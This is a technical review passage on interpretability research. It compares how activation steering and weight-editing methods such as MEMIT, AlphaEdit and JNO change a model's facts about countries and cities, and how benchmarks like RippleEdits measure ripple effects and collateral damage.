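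Even a score above 0.5 may be due mostly to the trained mask rather than the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders whose feature directions were frozen at their random starting values. These still scored 0.57 to 0.62, about as well as fully trained autoencoders in the same experiments. With thousands of random directions available, a trained mask can apparently combine them to change one attribute and leave the others alone, even though no single direction represents a country.

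### Why copying the whole vector fails

*MIB* repeated the test on two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, for the country, continent and language of cities. The researchers kept only the questions that the models answered correctly without editing. They then tried edits at each layer, at the last token of the city's name and at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best layer.

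| Method | Gemma: country | Gemma: continent | Gemma: language | Llama: country | Llama: continent | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 67 | 85 | 70 | 64 | 83 | 70 |
| Neurons, learned mask | 65 | 71 | 58 | 59 | 80 | 64 |
| Sparse features, learned mask | 56 | 72 | 59 | 57 | 72 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 57 | 62 | 56 | 53 | 62 | 57 |

Half of the test questions ask about the attribute the edit targets and half ask about another, so an edit that does nothing again gets about 50 percent. The whole-vector results are close to that level because the copied vector carries every attribute. If the researchers copy Tokyo's vector into the position of the token "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan, which this test counts as correct, but also say that its people speak Japanese, which the test counts as wrong.

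Copying the whole vector at the last token of the prompt fails for another reason. In the late layers, that vector mostly encodes the next word. If the source prompt is "People in Tokyo speak", copying its final vector into "Paris is in the country of" would probably make the model answer "Japanese" instead of "Japan", even though the country is the attribute that should change. DAS can avoid this problem by copying only an eighth of the vector's dimensions. In Gemma, it separated the country best at this token in layers 18 and 19.

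Accuracy was generally lower when the source prompts were sentences from Wikipedia, which do not ask for any attribute, so the model is less likely to retrieve the city's country. Country was the hardest of the three attributes for almost every method. Even DAS, the strongest method, isolated it only modestly, and its figures for country fall to 57 and 58 percent when averaged over all layers instead of taken at the best one.

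Copying the whole vector fails to change one attribute of a city without changing others, but this is a good sign for replacing one place with another. It suggests that the vector at a city's name contains its country, continent and language together. A researcher who wants an edit to change all of them can copy the whole vector, and needs a learned subspace only to keep some of them unchanged.

### Whether isolation is a fair demand

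By Cohen and colleagues' standard, changing a city's country should also change its language, so isolation penalises some edits that they would accept. Whether two attributes were causally linked did not predict how hard they were to separate. Edits separated country from continent almost completely in GPT-2. Even multi-task training did not separate latitude from longitude in Llama2-7B, although neither implies the other and Huang and colleagues consider them the least correlated of the pairs they compare. Both have small numbers as answers, and the questions about them look alike, so the model may represent them along overlapping directions. Country and language were also hard to separate, while language and continent were not. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the cause lies more in the model than in the choice of method.

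A low isolation score can thus mean that later layers worked out a new language from the new country, that the model stores the two attributes in overlapping places, or that the edit damaged the model's answers. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, the answer "Japanese" for its language fits the new country and "Polish" is a sign of damage, but isolation counts both as the same failure. Telling them apart requires recording how often each attribute takes the source city's value, as Huang and colleagues do in a separate analysis. Text formats complicate even this measure. Most time zones in the data begin with the continent's name, as in "Europe/Paris", so a push towards "Asia" is enough to spoil the answer about the time zone.

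High isolation can also be misread. MDAS trains the edit to keep the continent unchanged, so it may find a subspace that leaves out whatever the later layers would have used to update the continent. Success shows that some edit can change the country without changing the continent, but not that the model would keep Paris in Europe if it came to represent the city's country as Japan in the normal way. Researchers can also use the training data to shift the balance between changing one attribute and preserving the others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which learns a language subspace in Llama-3.1-8B, uses five times as many training pairs about the language as about the other attributes.

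Recent work such as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) still requires methods that aim to locate a single attribute to change that attribute without changing others. This isolation requirement is a poor test of steering from one country to another, because an edit that gives Paris the country, continent and language of Tokyo would score badly even though all three answers are correct for Tokyo.

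### Carrying a replacement over to another question

When the whole entity changes, the natural comparison is the same model run on a question containing the new name. In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure how closely a change recorded in one question can reproduce the effect of the new name in another.

1. Run the model on "What is the capital of France?" and again with "Japan" in place of "France". Halfway through the layers, record how the vector at each token differs between the two runs, from the name onwards.
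2. Run the model on "What is the currency of France?", add the recorded differences at the same depth, and let the remaining layers finish.
3. Run the model on "What is the currency of Japan?" and compare its output with that of step 2.

Chen and colleagues began their experiments with 140 factual questions from an established dataset and later added two new sets of similar size. They illustrate the method with an example from an earlier experiment, in which JDeveloper replaces SLIB in questions about software. For each new question, they combined the differences from two source questions and stretched them to fit the new question's length. The old and new names always had the same number of tokens.

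They did not simply check whether the answer changed. In the country example, they would compare two answers that are both correct for Japan, one to each question. The contrast for the currency question is

c = log P(yen) − log P(Tokyo)

For the capital question, the two terms change places. Let δc be the change in c when the prompt really names Japan, and δĉ the change that the transferred differences produce. The error is |δĉ − δc|. If one predicts no change at all, the error is the full size of δc, so the share of error removed is

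1 − (average |δĉ − δc|) / (average |δc|)

In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average error fell from 2.869 to 1.572, a 45 percent reduction. The reduction was 49 percent in Llama-3.2-1B and 22 percent in Gemma-2-2B. These prompts were plain text without the start token, which Llama and Gemma normally receive at the beginning of every text. When the researchers restored the token, the reduction for Gemma-2-2B rose to between 58 and 68 percent across three sets of questions. The token also made the true changes larger, so the percentages with and without it are not directly comparable. Still, the missing token could have led researchers to conclude that Gemma hardly reuses a name's representation from one question to the next.

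The recorded differences might work only because they already push towards particular output words. To test this, Chen and colleagues added the change in the source question's final scores directly to the target question's scores, skipping the later layers. In the plain format, this removed almost none of the error in the smallest Qwen and Gemma models, and it increased the error by 12 to 28 percent in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One would expect this if the change from the capital question mostly pushes towards "Tokyo". The later layers must therefore help adapt the change to the currency question.

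But going through the later layers helped much less when the source questions asked for the same kind of fact as the target question. A planned test of the remaining advantage failed in all six models. The later layers help most when the recorded output would otherwise give the answer to the wrong question.

### A shared shift and a shift for each question

Chen and colleagues then split the change into two parts. Let δc₁ be the change in the contrast for the capital question and δc₂ the change for the currency question. Then

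s = (δc₁ + δc₂) / 2

h = (δc₁ − δc₂) / 2

The part h is a shift that both questions share, for instance towards "Tokyo" and away from "yen" regardless of the question. The part s is specific to each relation and measures how far each question shifts towards its own answer.

For example, suppose that replacing France with Japan raises the contrast for the capital question by 5 and lowers the contrast for the currency question by 3. Then h = 4 and s = 1. The replacement makes "Tokyo" more likely relative to "yen" in both questions, with a small extra shift towards the right kind of answer in each. "Yen" can still be ahead of "Tokyo" on the currency question if its initial lead was large enough.

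Suppose the transferred differences change the two contrasts by +4 and −4. The errors are 1 and 1, compared with 5 and 3 for predicting no change, so the transfer removes 75 percent of the error. But s is zero, because the transfer reproduces the general association between Japan and Tokyo without any of the shift that depends on the question.

The small models in the plain format came close to this case. The transfer reduced the error in the shared part by 34 to 62 percent, but it did not reliably reduce the relation-specific error in any of these models. In Llama-3.2-1B, it reduced the overall error by 49 percent but increased the relation-specific error by 11 percent. The relation-specific part accounted for only 9 to 38 percent of the variance in the true change, and for less in the small models than in the large ones, so most of the true change was shared.

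The transfer worked better in larger models. On two new sets of questions, it reduced the relation-specific error by 34 to 36 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whereas differences recorded for another replacement reduced it by at most 5 percent. Gemma also improved reliably on the original questions when its start token was included. The weak results for small models are therefore a poor indication of how well the transfer works in models that answer factual questions more accurately.

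A further experiment gives more direct evidence that the later layers adapt the change to the question. The researchers recorded differences from neutral prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the name, and added the same change to the name's tokens in both questions. Because the change is identical, it cannot explain the difference if one question shifts towards the capital and the other towards the currency. Adding the recorded change reduced the relation-specific error in 60 to 83 of 99 groups of questions, depending on the model, and was more effective than adding random changes or changes for another name. In Qwen and Llama, most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers prevented the later layers from reading the name's tokens at the answer. Zahedi and colleagues likewise found, when they swapped countries in Gemma, that the position of the edit matters because later tokens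 get the information from the name.

Most steering adds one direction, whereas these transfers change each token separately. Chen and colleagues tried 90 ways of building a single vector, chose the best for each model, and compared it with copying the changes token by token. The single vectors removed 13 to 48 percent of the error, depending on the model, and the token-by-token changes removed 47 to 70 percent. In all six models, a basic version that added the unscaled change from the name's last token to that token and every later one was worse than predicting no change. One direction for Japan may therefore reproduce considerably less of the effect of the name Japan, even if it produces the right capital.

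### When the right answer comes first

A model's top answer changes as soon as another answer scores higher, so it shows little about how far the scores have moved. Even if the top answer changes on one question but not the other, the edit may have had the same effect on both. In the following example, with invented scores, an edit adds 6 to the scores of both "Tokyo" and "yen" on both questions.

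| Question about France | Paris | Tokyo | Euro | Yen | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, before | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Paris |
| Capital, after | 10 | 11 | 4 | 7 | Tokyo |
| Currency, before | 4 | 1 | 10 | 5 | Euro |
| Currency, after | 4 | 7 | 10 | 11 | Yen |

Both top answers are now correct for Japan, but the edit did the same thing in each case. The question already favoured capitals or currencies, much as in Chughtai and colleagues' account of factual recall. The right Japanese answer leads the wrong one by 4 both before and after the edit, so by Chen and colleagues' measure the edit would have removed none of the error. If the prompt had named Japan, that lead might have grown to 10 or more.

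A model could therefore give the right capital and currency after a country swap because the swap pushes it uniformly towards words about the new country. The success rates for the swaps in Claude and the country features in Gemma do not rule this out. Claims that later layers looked up each fact need other support, such as the earlier effect of concept swaps in Claude or the experiment with neutral prompts.

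Counting only top answers can also understate an effect, because a strong push toward the new answer counts as a complete failure if the old answer stays slightly ahead. Chen and colleagues also let the models write freely after a transfer from questions about another relation. Only 5 to 23 percent of the resulting texts matched what the model wrote when the prompt contained the new name, although the same kind of transfer had removed a large share of the error in the scores.

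Their measure also leaves out part of the effect of changing the country. In the example above, "Tokyo" and "yen" both gain 6 points on "Paris" and "euro", but the contrast compares only the two Japanese answers, so it doesn't count this shared gain. The small models also typically gave the scored answers a total probability of less than one in 10,000, so the experiments partly measured shifts among answers that the models would almost never have produced. A test on countries could use facts that the model knows well, report the scores of all four words, and compare them with the scores when the same questions are asked about Japan.

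## Whether edits to a model's weights carry associated facts

Steering affects a model only during the run in which it is applied. Editing the model's weights instead changes a stored fact in every later run. Researchers developed such edits to correct wrong or outdated facts without retraining, and their tests of which other facts change as a result have been more systematic for weight edits than for steering.

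### How a weight edit works

MEMIT, the method introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), edits W, the last matrix of an MLP. It treats W as a lookup table in which a key k identifies a subject, such as France, and the value v = Wk carries facts about that subject. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) explains the steps. To make a model answer that the capital of France is London, researchers record the key at the last token of "France", averaged over several texts placed before it. They then search for a vector δ that makes the model answer "London" when added to the residual stream at that token. Finally, they change W so that its output for that key includes δ. MEMIT divides the change among several layers and can edit many facts at once.

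The vector δ is therefore a steering vector for one answer. SUIT, Park and colleagues' own method, is even closer to a country swap. It learns one direction that favours the new answer and another that favours the old one, then swaps how much of each is present in the residual stream.

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives MEMIT's formula for the change to W. For a single fact it reduces to

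Δ = r kᵀ(C + kkᵀ)⁻¹

where r is the desired value minus the current one, and C summarises the keys that the layer already handles. For any other key k′, the edit adds

Δk′ = s r, with s = kᵀ(C + kkᵀ)⁻¹k′

Since s is a single number, the edit adds the same vector r everywhere, in larger amounts when the key is more similar to the edited one. Other questions about France have similar keys, so they also get a push designed to produce "London". If an associated fact needs a different new answer, later layers have to compute it.

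Editing a fact leaves some of its consequences unchanged. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

### The RippleEdits benchmark

Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark in 2023 to test such consequences, which they call ripple effects, using six criteria. The table illustrates five of them with their edit that moves Rome from Italy to France, and the sixth, preservation, with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

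| Criterion | Example question | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which part of Europe is Rome in? | Western Europe, like France |
| Compositionality I | What is the capital of the country Rome is in? | Paris |
| Compositionality II | Which country is the city with the Colosseum in? | France |
| Subject aliasing | Which country is the Eternal City in? | France |
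| Relation specificity | Which river runs through Rome? | The Tiber, as before |
| Preservation | Who is another sibling of Prince? | Tyka Nelson, as before |

The benchmark contains 4,000 edits to facts from the Wikidata database, with about 19 to 27 questions per edit. Half of the edits add recent facts. The other half introduce false facts, 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular subjects.

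Cohen and colleagues tested MEMIT, its predecessor ROME and a third method, MEND, on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits that changed the target fact, and only questions the model could answer beforehand. Average accuracy was 38 to 66 percent. Popular subjects were especially difficult. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ROME scored 53.8 percent on logical generalisation for random subjects but 5.5 percent for popular ones. Countries such as France are likely to be difficult for the same reason, because many facts depend on them.

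A much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact, beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, and by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter model. Both models could therefore work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, so missing knowledge alone does not explain their failures after a weight edit.

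In a sample of 200 failures for each combination of model and method, the model no longer gave its original answer in at least 68 percent of cases. It gave a different wrong answer or declined to answer, for example by saying "unknown". The weight edits therefore often changed the model's answer to the associated question without producing the right one. Failed concept swaps in Claude usually left the original answer in place.

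### Recent scores

Park and colleagues tested three methods on 100 edits about popular subjects. AlphaEdit, a later method, restricts each edit to directions that the keys of existing knowledge do not use. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 19 | 21 | 26 |
| Compositionality I | 26 | 48 | 50 |
| Compositionality II | 0 | 0 | 0 |
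| Subject aliasing | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 22 | 60 | 50 |
| Preservation | 7 | 100 | 100 |

AlphaEdit and SUIT do far better than MEMIT at keeping existing facts, but all three fail on most logical consequences of an edit. All three also score zero on compositionality II, where the question describes the subject without naming it. They may fail there because the edit depends on a key recorded at the subject's name, and the question does not contain that name.

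Results vary greatly between studies, however. MEMIT's 13 percent on subject aliasing is far below the 87 percent or more that Cohen and colleagues found for every combination they tested. They also found that MEMIT scored well above zero on compositionality II with an older model. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) used the same subjects for every method and checked that each edit had been applied. As in the original study three years earlier, retrieval, which puts the new fact in the prompt, scored higher than editing the weights. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, retrieval scored 0.438, AlphaEdit 0.168 and ROME 0.145.

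### When the currency should stay the same

Whether a test should label currency as an associated or unrelated fact depends on the edit. In their June 2026 study of ripple effects, Huang and colleagues use the example of changing the US president from Biden to Trump. The first lady should change from Jill Biden to Melania Trump, but the currency, capital, language and continent should stay the same. If the edit instead replaced the United States with Japan, all of these would have to change.

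Huang and colleagues sorted the facts around each edit in this way and tested five methods on GPT-J, editing only the main fact. On average, the edits correctly updated 63 percent of the facts that should have changed, but they also broke 65 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit had one of the highest rates of correct changes, 67 percent, and the highest rate of damage, 71 percent.

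The damage increased as the keys of the preserved facts became more similar to the edited key, as MEMIT's formula would suggest. Correct changes were most common at moderate similarity. When two facts had very similar keys but needed different new answers, it was difficult to produce both with the edit.

Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), therefore plans the new values for the main fact and its associated facts together. It minimises

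Σ −log P(new answerᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term makes each new answer likely. The second limits the size of each change, more strictly when the key is close to the key of a fact that should be preserved (a high dᵢ). The third keeps the values of two edited facts close together when their keys are similar (a high sᵢⱼ). JNO cancels the edit if too many of the planned values fail to produce their answers, which happened for about 4 percent of requests.

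They compared the methods on 839 edits about popular subjects, which they applied in successive batches to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table gives some of the scores in percent. "Reasoning" combines the two kinds of compositionality.

| Method | Logical generalisation | Reasoning | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 60.5 | 43.2 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| SAKE | 62.5 | 49.3 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
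| SUIT | 61.6 | 48.4 | 58.2 | 47.6 |
| JNO | 72.1 | 58.2 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

JNO is clearly the best of these methods at both changing and preserving facts, though part of its advantage comes from cancelling difficult edits. When it applied every edit, it scored 66.4 percent on logical generalisation and 57.2 percent on preservation, and its lead over SAKE shrank by roughly half.

But these scores don't measure whether editing one fact changes associated facts, because the researchers also edited the associated facts for every method in the table. If they change the president and the first lady together, a correct answer about the first lady doesn't show that the model inferred it. They did not use the benchmark's test questions to construct these extra edits, but the edits follow similar logical rules. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a limited set of edited facts cannot guarantee correct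 answers about others.

### Why edits spread to the wrong facts

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a property of two facts that predicts whether an edit to one changes the other. They used gradients, which show how the probability of an answer would respond to a small change in each weight. For a question q with answer a, and a related question q′ with answer a′, gradient similarity is

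cos(∇P(a | q), ∇P(a′ | q′))

If a small change to the weights raises the probability of the first answer, it changes the probability of the second by an amount roughly proportional to the dot product of the two gradients. When the gradients are highly similar, the same change therefore makes both answers more likely, even if the facts have no logical connection.

In edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, higher gradient similarity correlated with more successful ripple effects (up to 0.85). Gradient similarity also helped explain some errors. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original sentence and its negation were very similar, so the edit made the same answer more likely for both.

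Edited models also answered "Syria" when asked which language he speaks. For this question, the gradient for "Syria" was much more similar to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. The edit had made "Syria" more likely in several contexts without reliably making the answers that follow from the edited fact more likely. Gemma's "California" answers after late swaps are a similar failure.

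These results are correlations, and they apply only to facts that should change. Among facts that should stay the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change after an edit. Gradient similarity is therefore of little use for predicting which unrelated facts an edit will change.

*CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question with a simpler measure, CLaRE, which requires no gradients or edits. For each of two facts, CLaRE takes the residual-stream vector at the last token of the subject, from the last of the middle layers thought to store facts. It then computes the cosine between the two vectors. On 1,000 pairs of facts in Llama 3, the rank correlation between this cosine and the change in the second fact's log probability after the first was edited was 0.70 to 0.80, depending on the editing method.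 For gradient similarity, the correlation was 0.31 to 0.47. The correlations may be lower for randomly chosen facts, because the researchers selected pairs that covered a wide range of effects.

For each of 11,427 facts, they counted how many of the others had a cosine above 0.7 with it. Changes after an edit tended to increase sharply above this threshold.

| Fact | Entangled facts in GPT-2 XL | Entangled facts in Llama 3 8B |
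|---|---|---|
| Head of government of France | 289 | 55 |
| Capital of France | 258 | 43 |
| Official language of France | 243 | 52 |
| Currency of Spain | 233 | 43 |
| Official language of Poland | 242 | 85 |

The fact that Paris is the capital of France was entangled with about 2.3 percent of the other facts in GPT-2 XL and 0.4 percent in Llama 3. In both models, most of the highly entangled facts were about countries. In GPT-J, the 50 most entangled facts were all about actors and singers, and Kate Winslet's citizenship had the most connections, at 1,257.

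The counts measure similarity before any edit, although Baser and colleagues write that a fact "affects" this many others. They also depend on which facts are in the collection, and can include other facts about France that some edits should change. High similarity does not guarantee a large effect. In GPT-2 XL, changing Denmark's capital to London barely altered the probability of "Stockholm" for Sweden, despite a cosine similarity of 0.88 between the two facts.

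In another of their examples of a minimal effect, an edit to GPT-J that made London the capital of France changed the log probability of "Moscow" as Russia's capital by 1.03. This example is less reassuring because, if the logarithm is natural, the probability changed by a factor of about 2.8. A test that checked only the top answer could miss such a change.

RippleEdits would miss most changes to unrelated facts because its questions stay within two steps of the edited fact. For example, Cohen and colleagues say that editing the capital of France should not change what the model says about the population of Poland, but their benchmark does not test this.

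### How weight edits differ from steering

| | Weight edit | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers change | One or more weight matrices | The residual stream |
| Duration | Until they restore the weights | Only during the runs they steer |
| Where it acts | Any token whose key resembles the edited one | The tokens and layers they choose |
| Typical target | One fact about a subject | A concept, such as the country itself |

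*Scalpel and Brush* (2026) connects weight editing to steering. Each column of an MLP's last matrix is a direction that the model adds to the residual stream when a particular neuron is active. Editing a column therefore works like steering that applies only when that neuron is active, whereas adding a steering vector has an effect regardless of context.

A weight edit can still take effect in too many contexts. Park and colleagues ran edited models on a news text and found that the residual stream changed most at the last tokens of names, including names that no edit had targeted. With steering, researchers choose directly which tokens to change, but they have to know where the relevant concept is.

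*Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering vectors into permanent weight changes. For a steering direction v, it adds a multiple of v̂k̂ᵀ to a weight matrix W, where k̂ points along Wᵀv. For an input x, the size of the addition is proportional to v·(Wx), the amount of v that the matrix already produces. The edit can therefore strengthen or weaken an existing tendency. Editing with a Japan direction would have little effect on a prompt about France if the matrix produced almost none of that direction there, so this conversion alone may not reproduce a country swap.

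Weight edits stay in the model, so damage accumulates over repeated edits. When Park and colleagues used the editing method MEMIT to make 1,000 edits one at a time, its success rate fell to zero on all three models they tested. When they made the same number of edits in batches of 100, it was 76 to 92 percent. Researchers usually test each steering intervention on an otherwise unchanged model, so it would be unfair to compare its score with one measured after hundreds of weight edits.

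The 88 percent success rate of country swaps in Claude does not show that steering changes associated facts more reliably than weight edits do, even though scores on RippleEdits are often around 50 percent. A swap replaces France with another country, whose facts the model already knows. A typical weight edit changes one fact about France and requires the model to reconcile it with everything else it knows about the country. The models and questions also differ. Scores from *RAVEL* are not comparable either, because that benchmark counts it as an error if a city's language changes with its country.

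Even scores on the same benchmark can cover different edits. Cohen and colleagues exclude edits that fail to change the main fact, while Huang and colleagues include them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also excludes failed edits, so the conditions it compares are scored on different sets of edits. It found no difference in logical generalisation on the edits that succeeded under both conditions, but there were only eight or nine of these per model.

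Some researchers now use steering to change individual facts, which allows a closer comparison with weight editing. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) evaluates one such method with RippleEdits criteria. SAKE, another steering method, appears in the table of Huang and colleagues' results. It scored 2 to 8 points higher than AlphaEdit on the measures shown, using the same model and the same requests. However, both methods also received the associated facts as extra edits, so the comparison does not show which would change more of those facts after a single edit.

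## How steering affects facts with no link to the concept

Weight edits often damage facts that they should leave alone. To test whether steering does the same, researchers must ask the steered model about something other than the steered concept. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured how much steering damaged unrelated facts for 27 groups of prompts on Gemma-2-2B.

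### Measuring the change on unrelated prompts

Most of Billa's groups, or concept families, have two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia, and about 90 prompts for each. Billa built a difference-of-means direction towards one answer, added it on prompts with a different right answer, and recorded how much the target answer's probability rose (ΔP). To measure collateral damage, Billa compared the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts with and without steering, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

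D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability of word x before steering and Q(x) is its probability afterwards. For example, suppose that a model completes a sentence about the boiling point of water with "100" at 90 percent and "212" at 10 percent, and that steering changes these to 60 and 40 percent. The divergence is then

0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

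If steering changes nothing, the divergence is zero. If it lowers the probability of "100" only to 85 percent, the divergence is 0.011, and at 77 percent it is 0.057. The table gives Billa's results for some of the families, with the ratio of ΔP to the divergence.

| Concept family | ΔP | KL on unrelated prompts | Ratio | Length of the added vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal or bird | 0.132 | 0.010 | 13.8 | 57.8 |
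| Geography (towards "Spanish") | 0.240 | 0.027 | 8.8 | 98.0 |
| Even or odd | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3.4 | 13.9 |
| Europe or Asia | 0.198 | 0.059 | 3.3 | 112.5 |
| Solid or liquid | 0.146 | 0.056 | 2.6 | 117.2 |
| Arithmetic | 0.118 | 0.060 | 1.9 | 149.0 |

Steering between continents raised the probability of the target answer by about 20 percentage points, but it also changed unrelated predictions about as much as a drop from 90 to 77 percent would in the boiling-point example. The geography figures are the least certain because other tables in the paper give gains of 0.003 and 0.084 for the same group of concepts.

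The ratio alone can be misleading. Even-or-odd steering has a slightly better ratio than continent steering, although it hardly changed the target answer. Across the 27 families, the divergence closely followed the length of the added vector (a rank correlation of 0.96), so most of the divergence may come from that length rather than from the concept.

An average divergence also does not show which facts changed. An average of 0.059 over 50 prompts could come from a small shift on every prompt, or from one answer's probability falling from 90 to 3 percent while the other 49 stayed the same. Conversely, a shift from 51 to 49 percent changes the model's top answer but gives a divergence below 0.001. A study of unrelated facts therefore needs to report both the divergence and the number of answers that became wrong.

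Billa also steered prompts about London towards "Paris". Steering Gemma-2-2B at layer 22 of 26 produced text that placed Big Ben in the heart of Paris, while steering at the middle layer had no effect. The output of a second small model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, placed the British government in Paris and added that the French government is based there too. Billa chose layers where applying the model's output matrix to the residual stream already gave the answer, so steering may have directly made the word "Paris" more likely. This would also make "Paris" more likely on unrelated prompts, but the paper does not report divergence for this demonstration.

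### Why strength matters

Suppose each unit of steering strength raises the score of "Tokyo" by 2 relative to every European capital. Without steering, "Paris" leads "Tokyo" by 5 on a question about France's capital, and "Berlin" leads it by 9 on a question about Germany's. Below a strength of 2.5, neither answer changes. Between 2.5 and 4.5, the model gives Tokyo as the capital of France but still gives Berlin for Germany. Above 4.5, it gives Tokyo for both. In this example, steering can change only the intended answer, the capital of France, because "Berlin" starts with a larger lead than "Paris".

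Large steps can also damage answers unrelated to capitals. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it. If researchers add a perpendicular vector as long as the original, the sum is 41 percent longer, and rescaling shrinks the original content to 71 percent of its usual size. If the added vector is twice as long, only 45 percent is left. Later layers must then compute the boiling point of water from a weakened signal, in a vector unlike any they received in training.

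*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists possible reasons why performance falls at high steering strengths: vectors may be outside the normal range, and directions may overlap with other features. It also suggests that the necessary strength may vary between prompts, so a single setting could be too weak for one question and strong enough to damage the answer to another. Dual steering can reduce some of this disturbance.

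In an early demonstration of a strong concept edit in 2024, Anthropic researchers amplified a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model talked about the bridge. This was good evidence that the feature represented the bridge, but it did not test whether other answers stayed correct. Some later evaluations even reward models for bringing a concept into other subjects. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, point out that AxBench, a large steering benchmark, instructs models to include the concept even when it has no connection to the question.

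Anthropic's follow-up study, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), measured the side effects of steering 29 features related to social bias and political views. The researchers varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and tested the model on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. Accuracy changed little for any feature at factors between −5 and 5. Outside that range it fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The researchers estimated accuracy from only ten samples per question, so they could have missed small losses between −5 and 5.

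Some features affected subjects that their labels did not suggest, even at steering strengths that caused little loss of accuracy on general questions. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10 percent and its age-bias score by 13 percent. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the model's choices on immigration by 21.6 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for a feature about immigration.

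In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) set a limit on lost accuracy before choosing a steering strength. For four models and seven behaviours, Raj picked the strength that had the largest effect on the behaviour while keeping losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tested that setting on new questions. In this test, 37.5 percent of the settings chosen under the 1-point limit kept both a reliable effect and an acceptable loss, compared with 72.7 percent under the 3-point limit and 76.8 percent under the 5-point limit. Sampling noise probably explains part of the low figure for the 1-point limit, since it is hard to rule out a one-point loss with 1,200 to 1,500 questions per benchmark.

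### Why a random direction is the necessary control

Any sufficiently large change to the residual stream can alter a model's answers. If adding a Japan direction makes the model get the boiling point of water wrong, researchers need to check whether a random vector of the same length has the same effect. If it does, the error comes from the size of the edit, and a smaller step might prevent it. If only the Japan direction causes the error, that direction probably overlaps with something the model uses to answer the boiling point question.

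Steering with a random vector sometimes has little effect. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, random vectors with the same length as the analogy vector left the score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction changed the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. At the lower of these strengths, the learned direction still had a much larger effect, moving the behaviour up by 23.7 points or down by 17.8 relative to the random direction. Without the random direction as a control, the researchers would have attributed the whole change to the concept.

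Steering along random directions can also reduce accuracy across many tasks. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), it lowered average accuracy on 11 tasks by about 8 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the task used to set up the steering. A 10-point loss from steering along a country direction would therefore not be enough to conclude that the country representation was entangled with other knowledge.

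Two steering vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, because later layers respond much more strongly to some directions than to others. Raj therefore used three controls: random directions of equal length, directions built from examples with shuffled labels, and directions matched by their KL divergence on text unrelated to the behaviour. The learned directions changed the target behaviour much more than any of these controls did. For a swap from France to Japan, a swap from France to South Korea would be a useful further control. If both swaps changed the model's answer for the capital of Germany, the cause would be something the two edits share, such as removing a general European component.

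### Behaviour directions and factual answers

Most systematic tests of side effects use directions for behaviours, such as refusing requests or inventing facts. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity that these tests measure. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay intact. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same, and robust specificity means that it stays the same even on difficult or misleading prompts. For a country swap, a question about boiling water would test general specificity, a question about Germany's capital would test control specificity, and the same question about Germany after a misleading paragraph about France would test robust specificity.

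Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they steered the models to rely on a supplied text even when it contradicted their training. The control questions came without a text, so the models had to answer from what they had learned in training. Changes in accuracy on these questions ranged from −7 to +5 percentage points, and most were not statistically significant.

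Steering also mostly preserved general abilities, with some large exceptions. One method, which trains the vector directly to produce the desired answers, lowered MMLU accuracy in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 55 to 28 percent. Steering reduced robustness much more consistently, making models easier to mislead with irrelevant information and less resistant to adversarial prompts.

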